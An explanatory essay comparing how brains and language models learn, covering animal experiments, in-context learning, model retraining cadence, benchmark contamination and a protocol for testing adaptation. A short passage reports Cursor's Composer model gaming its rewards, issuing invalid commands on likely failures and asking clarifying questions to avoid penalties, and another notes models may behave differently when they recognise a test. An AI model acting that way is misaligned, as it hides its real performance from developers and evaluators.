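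Similar jumps occur when experimenters change the rules of a task. A rat might learn to press whichever lever has a light above it, and then, without notice, find that only the left lever gives a reward. Durstewitz and colleagues report that animals often need only a few trials to learn a new rule, and that performance can jump at about the same time as activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, shifts to a new pattern. This happens even with rules the animal hasn't met before. Animals also keep trying other options after finding one that works, so they lose some reward, but this helps them notice the next change. When a response stops being rewarded, they suppress it but don't forget it, and they resume it quickly if the reward returns.

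Behaviour can jump without an equally large change in the synapses. Durstewitz and colleagues suggest that a small change can make one stable pattern of activity disappear, so the network moves abruptly to another, just as a cup on a slowly tilted table eventually slides. The animal may also be returning to a rule it already knew. In a living brain, it is hard to tell how much of a quick recovery comes from new learning and how much from inference using old knowledge.

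It is also unclear which parts of the brain make fast learning possible. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a three-dimensional maze to test mutant mice that lacked both the neocortex and the hippocampus. The mutants started more slowly, mainly because they explored inefficiently, but they learned complex routes, transferred what they had learned to similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. This shows that a mammal can learn a maze quickly without a hippocampus. It doesn't show what the hippocampus does in an ordinary mouse, because the mutants' brains may have developed differently to make up for the missing parts.

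### New forces, inverted sight and rewired senses

*Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994) reports a force-field experiment in which eight people had to adjust to unfamiliar physics. They held the handle of a robot arm and made 10-centimetre reaches to targets on a screen. The robot pushed on the hand with a force f = Bv, where v is the hand's velocity and B is a fixed matrix. A hand moving along one axis at 0.4 metres per second met about 4 newtons of resistance and a sideways push of about 4.5 newtons. There was no force when the hand was still, so nobody could feel the change before starting to move.

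The first reaches veered off and hooked back towards the target. Over the course of 1,000 practice reaches, the paths became nearly straight again, and many participants said they no longer felt the force. On some trials the robot switched the force off without warning, and the hand then curved the opposite way, in roughly a mirror image of the early errors. This showed that people had learned to predict the force and push against it, because if they had only stiffened their arms, they would have moved straight on these trials. The mirror-image errors also appeared when they reached in an area where they had never practised with the force, so they had learned something more general than which push to make at each practised position.

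Experiments on inverted sight began in the 1890s, when George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017) tell the history in *The world is upside down*. At first Stratton failed to grasp objects, and tables and chairs seemed to hang in the air. He later reported that the world had come to look upright. In mid-20th-century experiments at Innsbruck, some people who wore mirrors said the same after about a week.

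An experiment published in 1999 tested this with four men who wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they rode bicycles and found their way through a crowded department store. But none said the world looked upright. The researchers also showed them shaded discs, which look like bumps when the bright side is at the top and like hollows when it is at the bottom. Three men kept judging the discs by the inverted image, while the fourth gave mixed answers from the fifth day on. Brain scans showed no reversal of the map of the visual field in the early visual areas. The men had learned to act correctly on an image that still looked upside down, which makes Stratton's account doubtful. However, a study of four people can't rule out that someone else might see differently.

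When the men took the goggles off, they felt dizzy for about half an hour but had no trouble readjusting. But people in the force field made large errors as soon as the force disappeared. A brain can evidently keep an old way of acting available while learning a new one, but it doesn't do so in every task.

The ferret experiments went further by changing which signals reached a part of the brain. Surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles. Neurons that responded to similar angles were grouped together, as in normal visual cortex, though the map was less orderly.

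The same laboratory used a behavioural test to study how the ferrets experienced these signals. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received light and right when they heard a sound. When light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated the signal as light (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). Their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal. The experiment shows that a brain region's input strongly influences what the region becomes, but the ferrets were rewired as newborns, and the new input came from eyes, which had evolved to supply a brain with images.

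### Closing windows

The brain's capacity for change declines at different ages in different regions. Durstewitz and colleagues note that the areas that first process sight, sound and movement stabilise early, while those involved in more complex thinking stay flexible for longer. Early stability lets later learning build on signals whose meaning no longer shifts, but it also makes some early losses permanent. A kitten with one eye kept closed during its first few months may never see properly with that eye, whereas an adult cat recovers from the same treatment.

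Young brains don't always adapt either. When experimenters surgically rotated cats' eyes, neither kittens nor adults learned to compensate. Within days they almost stopped using their sight, and many neurons in their visual cortex became less responsive. After the experimenters restored normal vision, these neurons recovered in the adults but not in the kittens. The same flexibility that let the newborn ferrets develop a new visual area left the kittens open to lasting damage.

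### Skills that get in each other's way

Brains don't fully avoid interference between old and new learning. In *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, people made between 13 and 369 reaches in one force field and then switched to the opposite field. The earlier practice slowed their learning of the second field. New learning also interferes with old learning. In *Distinct Haptic Cues Do Not Reduce Interference when Learning to Reach*, people who returned to their first field after learning the opposite one did no better than when they had first started.

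In that experiment, some people held a differently shaped handle for each field. They could have used the handle to tell which force to expect, just as the two-weight program used the number c to tell which game it was playing. The different handles made no difference, even for people who believed that the two fields belonged to two different objects. Other studies have found that people can learn conflicting tasks together, so the kind of cue and the order of practice probably matter.

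Consolidation, the process that stabilises a memory, does not fix a skill permanently. Mattar and Ostry (2007) found that performance reflected a weighted average of everything a person had learned in earlier sessions, and that the weights kept changing afterwards. Still, people in other experiments have recalled more than one force field up to five months later with little loss.

### Slow skills and inherited help

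Animals can also learn very slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues compare their maze with a common laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel to the right when a light appears on the left. The mouse has only two options, yet it needs about 10,000 attempts over three to six weeks, and even then it typically gets only two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect performance. Monkeys may need months to learn similar tasks. Some of the errors may come from curiosity, since giving the wrong answer is the only way to explore in such a box, but curiosity seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

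The four men with goggles also learned some skills faster than others. They were soon walking, but at the end of the experiment they still took twice as long as before to build objects from small bricks. Expertise takes longer still. Simon and Chase estimated in 1973 that nobody became a chess grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation.

Evolution may explain much of the difference between the maze and the wheel. Mice naturally live in tunnels, so the general form of the maze was familiar even though its layout was new. When exploring, all the mice preferred to keep moving forward and to alternate left and right turns, with probabilities that varied by less than 0.03 between individuals. A simulated animal that followed these preferences, with no memory beyond its last move, covered the maze about 87 per cent as efficiently as the mice. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest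 that the preferences may be innate. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* similarly reports that mice learned the shape of a new space by exploring it but didn't have to learn from experience that a short route to shelter is better than a long one.

Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their behaviour to inherited wiring and relatively little to clever learning rules. But the genome can't list every connection. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. Specifying the targets of 100 trillion synapses one by one would take about 600,000 times as many. Genes must therefore encode compact rules for growing circuits, and Zador thinks this limit favours rules that work in many situations. How much these rules help in a new environment depends on how closely it resembles the ones in which the animal's ancestors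 survived.

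## How does a model's learning differ from a brain's?

An animal is born with wiring inherited from its ancestors, whereas a language model starts pretraining with random weights. Researchers disagree about which part of a brain's history pretraining corresponds to, and about whether in-context learning is more like a few seconds of working memory or a lifetime of experience.

### Is pretraining like evolution, childhood or reading?

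Ku and colleagues compare a model's learning with evolution, likening weights to genes and in-context learning to an organism's flexibility within its lifetime. Their example is the water flea, which grows a protective helmet and spines only when it detects chemicals from predators. They claim that the functions are similar and don't suggest that the mechanisms are the same.

One difference is that pretraining gives a model far more information than genes give a brain. Genes can hold only rules that guide the brain's growth, whereas pretraining sets every weight individually. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits, more than 450 times the capacity of the human genome. A model can therefore finish pretraining with detailed knowledge of Japanese history, which no animal is born with.

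Childhood matches pretraining better in some ways. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) points out that newborns can tell apart speech sounds from many languages. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at the others. Infants seem to do this by picking up statistical patterns in what they hear, which is roughly what a model does when it predicts text. But children learn to walk mainly by trying, and they are born with a nervous system that draws their attention to faces and voices. Reading and pretraining both use text, but a reader already knows a language and has seen many of the things the text describes.

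Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning (Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, 2026). This comparison fits the facts better than any of the one-to-one matches, but it is too loose to support many predictions.

### How much of a life fits in a context window?

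*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares in-context learning with working memory, since both depend on temporary activity. It compares in-weight learning with changes in synapses. In-context learning and working memory differ most in capacity. People can keep only a handful of items in working memory, while some models accept a million tokens, or about 600,000 English words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in that many in about three weeks, so even a context window this large holds far fewer words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

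Language models' retention in context can resemble human memory. People usually remember material better if they spread their practice out, up to a point. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, tested language models on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. With the weights frozen, some models retained a task best when the examples were a moderate distance apart in the context. Mamba and RWKV, which compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size, had the most human-like retention patterns but retained less than transformers did.

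The similar pattern may have a different cause. Between two study sessions, a person sleeps and their brain keeps changing, whereas a frozen model only processes other text.

### Rules, habits and the order of lessons

Russin's team also tested whether one network could reproduce effects that psychologists often explain with two learning systems. In an earlier experiment, people sorted items into two categories. If a simple rule separated the categories, such as short lines versus long ones, people learned better when the examples came in blocks, one category at a time. If they had to combine length and angle in a way that is hard to put into words, they learned better when the examples came in shuffled order. The differences were modest, at about half a standard deviation in the first case and a third in the second.

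The team built the same choice into an artificial task with 64 items and trained small transformers on it:

- A transformer that could learn only by weight updates did better with shuffled examples on both kinds of category. When the examples came in blocks, training on the second category overwrote the first.
- A transformer that had first practised on 12,000 other sorting tasks could learn a new rule from its context with frozen weights, and it did better with blocks. It struggled when there was no simple rule.
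- When the researchers let the practised transformer use both kinds of learning, it showed the human pattern. If it found the rule in its context, it made few errors, so its weights hardly changed. If it failed, the errors caused large weight updates, and then the shuffled order helped.

A second task tested whether the networks could combine what they had learned. Each coloured animal had a place on a five-by-five grid, with the colour giving one coordinate and the animal the other. In the original study, people saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. Of those taught in blocks, 47 of 58 managed this, compared with 36 of 60 taught in shuffled order. A transformer that could only update its weights learned the 9 examples but failed on the rest. A transformer that had practised on similar tasks placed the new combinations almost perfectly from context. GPT-3.5 and Llama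 2, two older language models, also did well without special practice, and did better when the examples came in blocks.

Finally, the team made the networks ignore some of the examples in their context at random. The networks learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but they remembered more when tested later without the context. People show the same trade-off when they have to keep more items in mind. They take longer to learn which response goes with each item, but they remember it better afterwards.

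These experiments show that one network can produce both sets of effects, but they are weaker evidence about where the effects come from in people. The small transformers did better when examples came in blocks because all of their practice tasks had come in blocks, while the human advantage may come from the structure of the brain. Language models in ordinary use also learn only in context, since their errors don't update their weights.

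### Fast learning in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex also learns at two speeds, according to a theory from DeepMind. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposes that dopamine slowly adjusts synapses in the prefrontal cortex and connected areas until the network there can learn through its activity alone.

The researchers demonstrated the idea with a recurrent network that received its own last action and reward as input. It had to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. They trained its weights on many such problems with reinforcement learning, then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for this task. When the two chances had always added up to 1 in training,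 the network found the better option faster, because a failure with one option was evidence for the other.

The fast process can differ greatly from the slow one that created it. People adjust more quickly when rewards change often, and so did the frozen network. The network's effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 at which training had changed its weights. Another simulation copied Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After long practice with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object to pick from a new pair. The network reached the same level in only 14 of 50 training runs, and the published curve averages those 14.

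Simulations show that a brain could work this way. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether one does. Their mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following these changes. The researchers then interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, in two ways:

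1. They used light to block an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. Mice that received this treatment throughout training improved more slowly than untreated mice. In mice that were already experts, it had no detectable effect.
2. They silenced the region's activity in about 13 per cent of trials. In those trials, recent rewards largely stopped influencing the experts' choices.

So the slow improvement depended on changes to synapses, while the fast adjustments depended on neural activity. Hattori's team could not rule out that other, shorter-lived synaptic changes also contribute to the fast adjustments.

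In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded prefrontal neurons in four rats as the animals learned that a food patch ran down while they stayed and recovered after they left. Late in training, the activity reset while a rat was still travelling to another patch, before it could know whether a reward was there. This newer evidence fits the theory, but a recording can't show that the activity caused the rat's choices.

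The role of dopamine is less clear. Wang's team suggested that it might also carry information about recent rewards directly to the fast process. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a task in which animals inferred which option was currently the good one. Experiments that manipulated dopamine indicated that it did not cause those inferences.

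The resemblance to language models is in the general design. In both, slow changes to connections build a system that can then learn quickly without further changes. The details differ, since a recurrent network has to hold information about earlier inputs in its current activity, while a transformer can access each earlier token directly.

### When does a network rely on its weights?

Ku and colleagues tested their comparison with evolution by training small transformers in environments, some more predictable than others. In one task, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled characters, one of them the same as the character the network had to label, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. The researchers varied how often labels changed during training and how often the prompt gave the wrong label.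 In the other task, the network had to continue a wave from ten points on it, and they varied how fast the wave drifted and how noisy the points were.

Researchers tested whether a network relied on its prompt or its weights by giving it prompts that contradicted the current state of its training world. Networks from unstable worlds with reliable prompts followed the prompt, while those from very stable worlds mostly answered from their weights. The shift from prompt to weights was sharpest as stability approached 100 per cent.

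The one exception was that networks could keep using the labels in the prompt even in a perfectly stable world, if those labels were always right. An organism uses resources to maintain flexibility it doesn't need, but a transformer apparently doesn't have to. Ku and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on which solution is easier to learn. With all 1,623 characters, memorising the labels was hard, so in stable worlds the networks typically began by copying labels from the prompt and memorised them later. When the team cut the set to 100 characters, the networks memorised first and relied more on the prompt only later.

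These networks had only four layers, and each was trained on one kind of problem, so the results don't show how stable a language model's training would have to be before the model ignored evidence of a swapped controller.

### Learning during use

Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. Brains have no separate training phase, and an adult's synapses keep changing with experience.

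The usual reply is that models don't need to learn this way if enough fits in the context. Amodei gives the example of programming, where a new employee may take six months to understand a large body of code, while a model can read it into its context and start work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, objects that code is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the deficit matters most in work where people pick up unwritten habits and preferences over months. In February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within one to two years, and that models could do most valuable work without it.

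Fixed weights also have the advantage that a tester can examine the same weights everyone will use, whereas a system that kept learning could change after the test.

### Choosing lessons and acting on the world

A toddler with a new toy may experiment with it, watch another child or ask for help. For a language model, engineers choose the data, the order of training and the rewards. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts. They propose a system, which they acknowledge is only a sketch for now, with one part that learns by observing, one that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them according to signals such as surprise and uncertainty.

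Parents and schools also choose much of what children learn. Models, for their part, have some influence over their own training. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, and in SEAL, a model writes its own study notes. But people still supply the problems and decide what counts as success.

A related criticism is that models learn passively from text. A learner that only observes has trouble telling a cause from a coincidence, which is why the player in front of the red door had to try a blue one. But much writing describes what happened when people tried things, and developers now train models with rewards on tasks where actions have results, such as programming and using software. Patel asks why companies build so many of these practice environments if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei answers that companies want varied practice to produce general ability,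 just as models gained general ability when pretraining moved from a narrow collection of fiction to text from across the internet.

The remaining difference is how long the consequences of an action affect the learner. A child who touches a hot stove may avoid stoves for years, whereas a model that deletes the wrong file can be more careful for the rest of the session, but the mistake does not change its weights.

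### Moving memories into long-term storage

A brain can turn recent experience into lasting knowledge without outside help, partly by replaying it during sleep, when the brain shuts out most sensory input and blocks movement. A language model has no built-in process for moving useful material from its context to its weights. Developers can do this for the model, for instance by training it on questions it wrote about a document or by using Doc-to-LoRA to turn the document into an adapter, but someone still has to choose which experiences to store.

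A brain does not always rewrite an old memory when its behaviour changes. In *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal*, Ghosh and Zador (2021) taught mice to respond to sounds with particular actions and then reversed the rule. The mice adapted, but the pattern of synaptic strengths from the first training remained. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model on a reversed rule tends to overwrite the original one. A frozen model that is given the reversed rule in its context is more like the mice, because its weights still hold the original rule.

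### Data and energy

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day meets about 220 million words in 20 years. Alibaba pretrained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 100,000 times as much text. Amodei calls this gap a real puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter in practice, because a trained model learns quickly from its context.

Comparing only word counts also exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out most of what a person takes in. In 2006, Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings in guinea pigs that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 600 trillion bits by the age of four. Qwen3's training text, stored as plain characters, would take up about 1,000 trillion bits. The two totals aren't equivalent, since much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn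 language well.

Inherited knowledge explains another part of the gap in data. In 2018, Wang and colleagues noted that game-playing programs needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play, while people grasp the basics of a new game in minutes. Those programs began with random weights, whereas people rely on what they already know. Dubey's players were slower at a game when nothing on the screen was recognisable. The fairest comparison is therefore between a person learning a new game and a pretrained model learning a new game, where the gap in data is much smaller than for pretraining.

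The energy gap depends just as much on what is counted. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.8 million hours of processor time at up to 700 watts per processor. That comes to almost 22 million kilowatt-hours, about 6,000 times the brain's total. But the brain's figure leaves out the evolution that produced it, and millions of people can share one trained model. Using a model can also take little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app took 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds, though an agent that works for hours needs far more.

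### Copying what one has learned

Models have one clear advantage over brains in that their learning can be copied. Once a model has learned to use the swapped controller through training, a developer can load the new weights onto any number of machines, and every copy has the skill at once. People can't do this because no two brains have the same set of synapses, so the changes in one can't be transferred to another. A skilled player has to explain or demonstrate, and the learner has to practise. Writing lets people pass on a great deal, but each reader still has to learn it separately.

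Copying spreads mistakes just as reliably. It also doesn't combine what different copies have learned. Suppose one copy of the program y = wx has trained on the first game and reached w = 2, while another has trained on the second and reached w = −1. Averaging the two weights gives w = 0.5, which is wrong for both games. Larger networks have more room to keep two skills apart, but merging the networks can still cause interference between the skills.

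## How often are models retrained, and what must a fair test of adaptation control for?

A developer can give every copy of a model new weights within hours, but those weights then stay fixed until the next update. The time between updates depends on the kind of training. A developer can pretrain a new base model, train an existing one further, or make frequent small updates based on what users do. A customer can also fine-tune a private copy. Because these four kinds of training happen at different intervals, a model's behavior may have been updated last week even though its knowledge dates from last year.

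### New base models

Developers rarely announce when a pretraining run will start, but on 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off its next run from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and doesn't affect the models already on sale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

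The best public clue to the age of a commercial model's base is its knowledge cutoff, the date after which events are absent from its pretraining data. Google's documentation page *Gemini models* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was last updated in June 2025. Google gives the same cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released that November, so people who switched got a more capable model with no newer knowledge. The cutoff had moved forward seven months in each of the two previous generational changes, from November 2023 for Gemini 1.5 to June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 and then to January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

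OpenAI's training cutoffs have advanced less evenly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, and GPT-5.2 followed in December with a cutoff of August 2025. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for when its training data ends and one for how far it considers the model's knowledge reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, these were July and January of that year. People keep writing about an event for months or years after it happens, so training data has thin coverage of the last few months before any cutoff.

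Developers can update an old base model by continuing to pretrain it on newer text, much as Ibrahim's team continued pretraining an English model on German. A later training-data cutoff therefore doesn't prove that the developer started again from random weights.

### Further training of an existing base

A model's new name reveals little about the training behind it, as Google's releases in autumn 2026 show. The company unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

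Seven weeks is probably too short for four pretraining runs in a row. A week before Argon appeared, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said that Gemini 4 was in early post-training, the stage after pretraining. Google planned to release early results and then keep improving the model quickly, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026). This suggests that at least some of the later releases came from further training of a finished base. But pretraining runs can overlap. Neon produces about 110 tokens a second and Gemini 4 Carbon about 57, which may mean that Neon is a smaller network with its own weights. Google Cloud's *Google models* describes what each of the four models is for, but not how they are related.

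The cheaper Flash models arrived at a similar pace. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September, so the last two gaps were about three weeks each. Rival companies' models changed quickly too. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its interactive games in March 2026, it tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. By November, the top two models on Artificial Analysis's index were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The version numbers don't show how many new base models these releases involved.

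Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has been more open about the origin of its models. It trained both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, its coding model of May 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that skipping pretraining let the engineers get a useful model to customers quickly and then specialise it for the way customers used it.

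### Updates from daily use

Cursor also runs the fastest of the four clocks. Its Tab model suggests the next edit whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns the responses into training. In a simplified version of their method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

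0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, because the update rule applies to choices made with the current weights. Cursor therefore has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step, and the cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones.

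In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

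Composer also learned ways to get rewards without doing better work. At first the engineers discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

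Updating every five hours makes a model more useful on average, but it doesn't give each user a model that remembers what happened to them. If one programmer in a million has a swapped controller, that person's corrections make up a tiny part of the next update, and data from everyone else's normal controllers pushes the weights the other way. The gains Cursor reports are for ordinary programming, so they aren't evidence that frequent updates help with anything radically new. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would make an organisation's unusual habits a larger share of the data its model learns from.

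### Training by customers

A company can also fine-tune a private copy, often by training an adapter on its own documents or past work. It chooses its own schedule, and there is little public data on how often this happens. In one large example, Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 and Cursor did the training that followed.

A private copy of a model doesn't benefit from later improvements to the original. An adapter stores changes to one set of weights, so a customer who moves to a new base model usually has to train the adapter again. Two customers who name the same base model may be using systems that behave quite differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

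### What outsiders don't know

Developers seldom publish which puzzles, games and practice environments they trained a model on. Some also leave out basic dates. For example, Google states no knowledge cutoff for Gemini 4 Neon, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Neon*. A model behind a commercial interface may also use tools that a tester can't see.

Even requests that use the same model name can reach different models. On 9 March 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October, it retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and redirected requests for it to 3.8 Flash. Google lists these changes in its release notes, but a researcher who missed them could have started a long experiment on one model and finished it on another.

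Suppose a model fails at a new game in September and a model with the same name plays it well in November. The two scores alone cannot show why. If the weights stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the context, the notes, the harness or luck. If the developer replaced the weights, the new model may be better at working out new games, or it may have trained on this game or similar ones.

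### Signs that a model knows the test

Contamination originally meant that a model had seen the test questions during training. The ARC Prize Foundation guarded against this by keeping some of its grid puzzles secret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can weaken such a test without seeing any secret puzzle. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any the secret set could contain, so it has much less to work out in a new one.

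The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both of its first two tests. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons at length. The Foundation's prompt presented the grids as arrays of whole numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training.

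A lucky guess is unlikely, because even a model that knew the ten colours but not which number went with each would get both right only once in 90 tries. But this is one example from one model, and knowing the colour code is different from knowing how to solve the puzzles. ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could have picked up the code from web pages about them. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the training was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

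A test published after a model's knowledge cutoff is more likely to be new to the model than an older test, but it isn't certain to be. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, two months after Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff, although older ARC puzzles used the same format. Developers can also use newer material in the training that follows pretraining. Researchers who train models only on old text have more control because they can choose all the material.

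Secret puzzles can also leak when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send them there. The Foundation keeps a "semi-private" set for this purpose and accepts a small risk of leakage. It reserves its least exposed set for its offline competition, so that set is available only for testing systems that the organisers can run themselves. The strongest commercial models have to be tested on the semi-private set. A developer may promise not to train on data from the test, but the tester can't easily check.

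### A test protocol

A tester who wants to know whether a model adapted, and where the improvement is stored, can take these steps:

1. Fix the model. Record its exact version and the dates of the test, and finish every run before the developer replaces it. Downloaded weights are best, because nobody else can change them. In July 2026, Google deprecated the settings that control how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, so a tester may also need to repeat each run several times.
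2. Use environments that nobody has published, or generate new ones for each test. Giving an old game new colours is not enough. The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions put together.
3. Declare the harness, including its instructions, tools and notes, and keep it the same throughout.
4. Record the score on first exposure, before the model has had any practice. The Foundation gave its human players only one attempt at each game and didn't let them return to levels they had finished.
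5. Plot the score after each further episode, as in Langley's novelty response curve.
6. Erase the history and test again. This means removing the transcript, the summaries and any files of notes, since a single line in a forgotten file could contain the answer.

The harness matters because it can greatly change a score while the weights stay the same. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost of each puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

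Gains from a harness can also vary widely between games. The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of its games, and then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three that the builders had used, so the harness did help with one unfamiliar game. The evidence is therefore more mixed than *ARC-AGI-3* suggests when it presents these results as clear evidence that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. Still, a test on the first game alone would have made the harness look far more general than it was.

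Federico Cassano, an engineer interviewed about Composer's training, said that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment, so Cursor tries to imitate users' computers closely. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not predict what it does in a real environment that is equally new.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester follows the protocol with a newly invented game and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

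| Condition | Weights | History | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | Original | None | 10% |
| After ten episodes | Original | Kept | 60% |
| After erasure | Original | Erased | 10% |
| After training on the ten episodes | Updated | Erased | 45% |

The model's score rose from 10 to 60 per cent with the history in context and fell back to 10 without it, so the context accounted for 50 percentage points. After training, the updated model won 45 per cent of games without the history, so training preserved 35 of those points. The other 15 still depended on having the episodes in context.

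The third test is meant to catch mistakes. A frozen model with an empty context should perform as it did at the start. If it had won 30 per cent of games after the erasure, the tester would have to look for surviving notes, an unannounced change of model or luck. Erasing the transcript but keeping the notes would show how much the notes contributed.

Luck affects scores most when there are few games. If each score comes from 100 separate games, the 35-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points. With 20 games, the standard error is about 13 points, so the true gain could easily be 20 points or 50.

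The tester should also check where the 35 points came from before concluding that the model learned the game in its weights. The model may have memorised a route through the levels it practised on, in which case it might still win 45 per cent of games on those levels but only 12 per cent on new levels with the same rules. Training may also have taught it something unrelated to this game, such as how to format its moves. The tester can check this by training another copy on ten episodes of a different game. If that copy wins 30 per cent of games on the original, only 15 of the 35 points came from experience with the original game. Finally, the tester should retest the updated model on some of its old tasks, because learning the new skill may have damaged other abilities.

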